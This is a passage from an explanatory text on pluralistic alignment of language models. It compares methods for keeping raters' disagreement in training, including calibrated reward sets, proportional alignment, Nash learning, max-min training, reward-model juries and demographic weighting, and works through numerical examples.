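A developer can keep raters' disagreement in the training signal without building a separate model for every group or person. The best replacement for the average depends on what the finished model should do when people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims:

- **Overton pluralism** means showing the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
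- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a viewpoint that somebody specifies.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as people in a given population would.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50 percent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want one with exemptions, and 20 percent want no change. An Overton model describes all three positions. A steerable model prioritizes people with limited mobility in its answer when instructed to. A distributional model gives the three positions in 50, 30 and 20 percent of its answers.

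Each aim requires the developer to make a decision. For Overton pluralism, the developer has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. For steering, the developer has to list the permitted viewpoints, and the model can reduce a group to a stereotype. For distributional pluralism, the developer has to choose a target population, and the model reproduces harmful opinions as often as that population holds them.

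Overton pluralism has received the least work. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim and found only four that pursued it. An early system, Modular Pluralism, used one model to merge the outputs of others trained on different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives.

### A few rewards whose votes match the raters

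Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, an earlier work than the survey cited in previous sections, replace the single reward with a small set of reward functions. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to one. On any pair of answers, a function's whole weight counts as a vote for the answer it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if these votes match the raters' choices:

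average of (share of votes for a − share of raters who prefer a)² ≤ ε.

The average runs over prompts and pairs of answers from the starting model, and a perfect match has ε = 0.

Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer a to b. A single reward function gives a all of the vote or none of it, so its smallest possible squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two functions can match the raters exactly if the one that favors a has a weight of 0.7 and the one that favors b has a weight of 0.3. Matching many pairs at once is harder because the weights are the same for every pair. These two functions can only produce vote shares of 0, 30, 70 and 100 percent, so a pair that splits raters evenly leaves a squared error of at least 0.2² = 0.04.

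A Bradley–Terry reward trained on all the votes can also represent the 70 percent, as a reward 0.85 higher for a than for b. But when the developer trains a language model on that reward with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a over b by about 4,800, so the model almost never produces b. With two reward functions, the developer can train a language model on each and use the second model for 30 percent of requests.

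Halpern and colleagues need only the vote shares, with no rater IDs or group labels. They build the set in stages:

1. Train a reward model to match the vote shares.
2. For each pair, subtract the set's current vote share from the raters' share.
3. Train another reward model on these gaps, leaving the earlier ones unchanged.
4. Recalculate all the weights to minimize the error, and return to step 2 until the error on held-out data stops falling.

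In the example, let a be the first answer in the pair. The first reward model scores a higher than b, so the set's share is 100 percent and the gap is −0.3. This gap pushes the next model toward b, and the best weights are then 0.7 and 0.3.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, and their staged method is a heuristic with no guarantee. A calibrated set could include a function that most raters would strongly reject, but Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration.

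They trained sets of eight reward models on each of four datasets. Three contained human votes, and the fourth used the scores of ten existing reward models. As a benchmark, they calculated the error of an ideal single reward that always chose the majority's answer, even on new prompts. Two to four reward models were enough to beat this benchmark on every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six.

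This benchmark is demanding in one way, since no real reward model identifies every majority. But it leaves out the size of the score gap, which a Bradley–Terry model converts into a probability, such as 70 percent. The experiment therefore shows that a few functions can represent disagreement better than any single ranking can, but not that they predict vote shares better than Bradley–Terry probabilities do. The functions within each set ranked new answers differently, but Halpern and colleagues measured this on sampled answers and did not train a language model on each function.

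The method needs several raters for every pair, so it can't be used on PRISM. Even with four raters, the estimate is rough. If 70 percent of all raters prefer one response, the share among four random raters is typically off by about 23 percentage points.

The set can serve any of the three aims. A developer can show users an answer from every model, choose the model closest to a user's stated preference, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

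### Answers in proportion to their supporters

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, pursue the distributional aim with one language model. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of raters who like it best. Their method satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if raters move an answer up their rankings, its probability does not fall.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model favors it too.
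- **Population-proportional alignment:** each answer's probability is at least a fraction α of the share of raters who rank it first.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** the probability that a group can gain for its favorite by misreporting has a limit, which depends on the group's true size.

Standard RLHF violates the last two. If 51 percent of raters prefer a to b, RLHF without a drift penalty always produces a, but if two percent of raters switch from a to b, it always produces b.

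Comparisons don't directly reveal how many people rank an answer first, but they do set an upper limit. Anyone who ranks y first prefers it to every other answer, so y's first-choice share can't exceed its lowest win share. Kim and colleagues call this limit u(y) and set

probability of y = u(y) / (sum of u over all the answers).

In an earlier example, 60 percent of raters rank three answers a, b, c, and 40 percent rank them b, c, a. The lowest win shares are 60 percent for a, 40 percent for b and zero for c. These add to 100 percent, so the method gives a and b probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, which match their first-choice shares.

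The limits aren't always so informative. If every pair among a, b and c splits raters evenly, each answer has a limit of one half and gets a probability of one third. But these comparisons could come from a population in which half the raters rank the answers a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Nobody in that population ranks b first, so a and c each get only two thirds of their proper share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons alone can guarantee an α above 2/M with M answers, which is a fifth when there are ten answers.

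A developer may want to favor the majority's choice more strongly. Kim and colleagues add a dial, here called t, by making each probability proportional to

u(y) × e^(t × u(y)).

In the example with 60 and 40 percent, a's probability is 60 percent when t is 0, 80 percent when t is 5, and 92 percent when t is 10. As t grows, the probability moves entirely to the answer that beats every other by majority, if there is one. A rule that always gives that answer all the probability can't also be proportional, because the favorites of the other raters would get none.

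Kim and colleagues tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. With the dial at zero, the recommended movie beat a randomly chosen one 60 percent of the time, and α was 0.49. Turning the dial up raised the win rate to 78 percent, the same as RLHF's, and lowered α to zero. Some loss in win rate is unavoidable, because recommending a minority's favorite lowers the average.

The evidence for language models is weaker. On 52,000 prompts with simulated raters who preferred different styles, α was 0.50 with the dial at zero and 0.38 with DPO, while the win rate fell by less than a point. When the raters preferred different levels of expertise, α was 0.14 with the dial at zero and 0.13 with DPO. GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the trained models' answers, which added noise.

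A developer who knows each rater's preferences can achieve exact proportionality with a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule, assuming people's utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. They also show that a single model can reproduce the lottery's average effect on everyone's welfare, exactly or as closely as desired, so the developer doesn't have to pick a person for each request.

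### When majorities go in a circle

Majorities can contradict one another even if every rater is consistent. Suppose 40 percent of raters rank three answers a, b, c, 35 percent rank them b, c, a, and 25 percent rank them c, a, b. Then 65 percent prefer a to b, 75 percent prefer b to c, and 60 percent prefer c to a. Whichever answer the model gives, a majority would prefer a different one. A single reward must still rank the answers, and pooled training ranks b first because it has the highest Borda score, even though 65 percent of raters prefer a to b.

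A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing probabilities for the answers instead of a single winner. It is a mix that no other answer, or mix of answers, beats on average. In the example, it gives a 50 percent, b 20 percent and c 30 percent. Against b, this mix wins

0.5 × 65 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 25 = 50 percent

of comparisons, counting b against itself as a tie. The calculation also gives 50 percent against a and against c.

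Nash learning from human feedback extends this idea to open-ended text. The developer trains a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts the share of raters who prefer each. The language model then competes against answers from versions of itself, and training rewards it for producing the preferred answer. The target is the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

choose π to maximize the lowest value of P(π beats π′) over all rival policies π′.

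A policy here is the set of probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that, for one prompt with a fixed list of answers and no drift penalty, the solution is a policy called a maximal lottery. In practice, developers add a drift penalty, as in RLHF.

The table compares three methods on two groups of raters, without a drift penalty.

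| Raters' rankings | Pooled reward | Maximal lottery | Proportional method, t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% a, b, c; 40% b, c, a | b | a | a 60%, b 40% |
| 40% a, b, c; 35% b, c, a; 25% c, a, b | b | a 50%, b 20%, c 30% | a 40%, b 35%, c 25% |

A maximal lottery randomizes only when no answer beats all the others. If 51 percent of raters prefer a to every alternative, the lottery always picks a. Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't match first-choice shares, as with b's 20 percent. Nash learning therefore doesn't achieve distributional pluralism. It suits a developer who wants majorities to decide and needs a sensible result when they conflict.

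Nash learning also has the low worst-case distortion mentioned earlier, but it isn't monotonic, so an answer can become less likely after raters move it up their rankings. Near-copies of an answer can also affect the lottery, although exact copies don't.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, took a different approach, judging the model by the group it serves worst. They train the language model to maximize

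(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (drift from the starting model).

Each group of raters has its own reward model. If the developer doesn't know the groups, the method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats these two steps. In a test with two groups of simulated raters, it assigned every rater to the correct group after four rounds.

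Chakraborty and colleagues compared max-min training with pooled training, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the pooled language model beat the starting model 55 percent of the time by the majority's taste and 45 percent by the minority's. The max-min model beat it 57.5 and 60 percent of the time. However, the max-min model seems to have learned from equal numbers of both groups. A pooled model trained on an equal mix scored 56 and 52 percent, so much of the minority's gain may have come from balancing the data. The test also used only 50 prompts.

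Later work found that max-min training works poorly for the small groups it is meant to protect. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) varied the minority's share of the data and found that the share had to reach about 20 percent before the minority did nearly as well as the majority. This is because each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons. Their alternative learns features from all groups together, then learns separate weights on those features for each group. It raised win rates by up to 20 percent over max-min training in tests on movie reviews, mathematics and dialogue.

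Even with better estimates, it's still unclear whether the worst-off group should decide the outcome. In the earlier summary-length example, one type of reader prefers long summaries and another prefers short ones. Both value their favorite length at 4, a medium summary at 1 and the opposite length at 0. A third type values only medium summaries, at 1. With only the first two types, the max-min solution is to write long and short summaries equally often, which gives both types an average of 2. If 1 percent of readers belong to the third type, the solution is to write a medium summary every time. Compared with the equal mix, each reader in that 1 percent gains 1 point and every other reader loses 1.

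Wojtowicz and colleagues derive rules that maximize average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Such a rule might guarantee every type of reader at least 0.2, though someone has to choose that level. The model would then write a medium summary a fifth of the time and split the rest equally between long and short ones, and the other 99 percent of readers would still average 1.8.

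Comparing groups also requires a common zero point for their rewards, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't supply. Adding 2 to every score in one group's reward model wouldn't change any of its predicted preferences, but it could change which group counts as worst off.

### A jury of reward models

The methods so far build the rule for combining preferences into training. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, instead combines preferences with an explicit vote each time the model answers. The method has four steps:

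1. Use comparisons with rater IDs to learn a few reward components that all raters share, plus personal weights for each rater. A rater's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its component scores.
2. For each request, have the language model write several different answers.
3. Select a jury of raters. Rank the answers by each juror's reward, and apply a voting rule to choose one.
4. As values change, collect a small number of comparisons from new raters and fit only their weights.

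If an answer scores 2 on one component and −1 on another, a rater with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives it 1.5 points, and a rater with weights of −0.5 and 1 gives it −2. Each rater needs only a few weights, so adding one takes little effort. Unlike the hard and soft schemes, this approach doesn't require retraining when the panel changes. A developer could draw the jury by sortition and publish the vote from each juror's reward model.

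Freedman tested the method with simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The components were six moral concerns from psychology, such as care, equality and respect for authority. With each rater's weights fitted to 20 comparisons, the estimated rewards ranked 86 to 91 percent of answer pairs correctly.

Juries of 30 then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, using four voting rules and 200 random juries for each setting. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With mixed juries, they did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the two rules based on first-choice votes favored the answer that 16th-century juries chose, while Borda and Copeland favored the 20th-century juries' choice. Each of these answers won in only 55 to 67 percent of juries under the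 rules that favored it. The voting rule and the random selection of jurors therefore mattered most where jurors disagreed.

This is a demonstration on three questions, and Freedman set the centuries' values by hand. The experiment also took the six components as given, so it doesn't show how well the method would learn them from real raters. Like any panel, a jury can choose only among the answers it sees.

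Anyone using the method also has to decide how long to keep old jurors. Keeping them longer gives a larger jury but includes more outdated opinions. Freedman proves that if a population's values shift by at most δ between surveys, keeping jurors from the latest five surveys adds an error of at most 2δ.

### Why equal weights predicted opinions better

A distributional model requires data on how opinions are distributed, but many questions have never been surveyed. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu and colleagues at Amazon instead use the simulated perspectives mentioned in the previous section. They combine the predictions for each demographic group in three ways. Population weights match each group's estimated share of the population, equal weights are the same for every group, and inverse weights are slightly higher for smaller groups.

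The table shows the average error on survey questions from 131 countries. The error is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the predicted and actual distributions are identical.

| Model predicting the answers | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
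| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights reduced the error by 0.5 to 3 percent, even though a population's opinion is by definition the average of its groups' opinions, weighted by size. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the model's predictions tended to be worse for groups with larger weights, so population weights gave the most influence to the least accurate estimates.

Suppose one group makes up 80 percent of a population, and 60 percent of its members support a policy, compared with 30 percent of the other group. Overall support is 54 percent. If a model predicts support in both groups correctly, weighting its predictions by population gives exactly 54 percent, while weighting them equally gives 45 percent. But if it predicts 90 percent for the large group and is right about the small one, population weights give 78 percent and equal weights give 60 percent, which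 is closer to the true figure.

The result therefore concerns compensating for errors in simulated opinions, and doesn't justify giving every group equal weight when real raters supply the preferences. Wu and colleagues don't know why the larger groups had larger errors, and they warn that equal weighting isn't a universal rule of fairness. They also only approximated the population weights, by multiplying the shares of separate attributes, such as age and religion, as if these were unrelated.

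The near tie between equal and inverse weights adds little support because the two weightings are nearly the same. With about 32 groups per question, the equal weight is about 3.1 percent. The inverse weight is proportional to one minus the group's share of the population, so a group with 10 percent of the population would get 2.9 percent and a group with 1 percent would get 3.2 percent.

A good overall match can also hide large errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other support an option. A model that predicts 20 and 80 percent instead is off by 60 points for each group, but its overall prediction of 50 percent is correct. Where they could, Wu and colleagues checked their predictions against survey records for individual groups. Generating several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the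 error within groups by 30 percent.

### What each method needs, and what the user gets

| Method | Data | Main cost | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton training | A set of reasonable views on each question | Longer answers | Several views, from which the user can choose |
| Pairwise calibration | Several raters' votes on each pair | A reward model and a language model for each reward function | Several answers, or one chosen by preference or at random |
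| Proportional alignment | Comparisons without rater IDs | About the same as RLHF, and more than DPO | One answer, drawn at random |
| Nash learning | Comparisons without rater IDs | A preference model and training against rival answers | One answer |
| Max-min | Comparisons with known groups, or with rater IDs | A reward model for each group | One answer |
| Jury | Comparisons with rater IDs | Several candidate answers for every request | One answer, chosen by vote |
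| Demographic Pluralism | Public population statistics | Many model calls for each question | Predicted opinion shares, which somebody must still turn into an answer |

Most of these methods produce one answer, so somebody must decide how to resolve the disagreement. Proportional alignment involves setting its adjustable parameter, max-min involves defining the groups, and a jury involves choosing the jurors and the voting rule. Showing several answers leaves more of the choice to the user, but the developer still decides which views to include.

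Random selection is a poor way to settle some disagreements. Suppose 70 percent of raters think a model should refuse a dangerous request and 30 percent think it should comply. A model that matches these shares complies 30 percent of the time, and a user who asks ten times has a 97 percent chance of getting the answer at least once. A rule against dangerous help works only if the model applies it every time, so the developer has to choose one side for all such requests.
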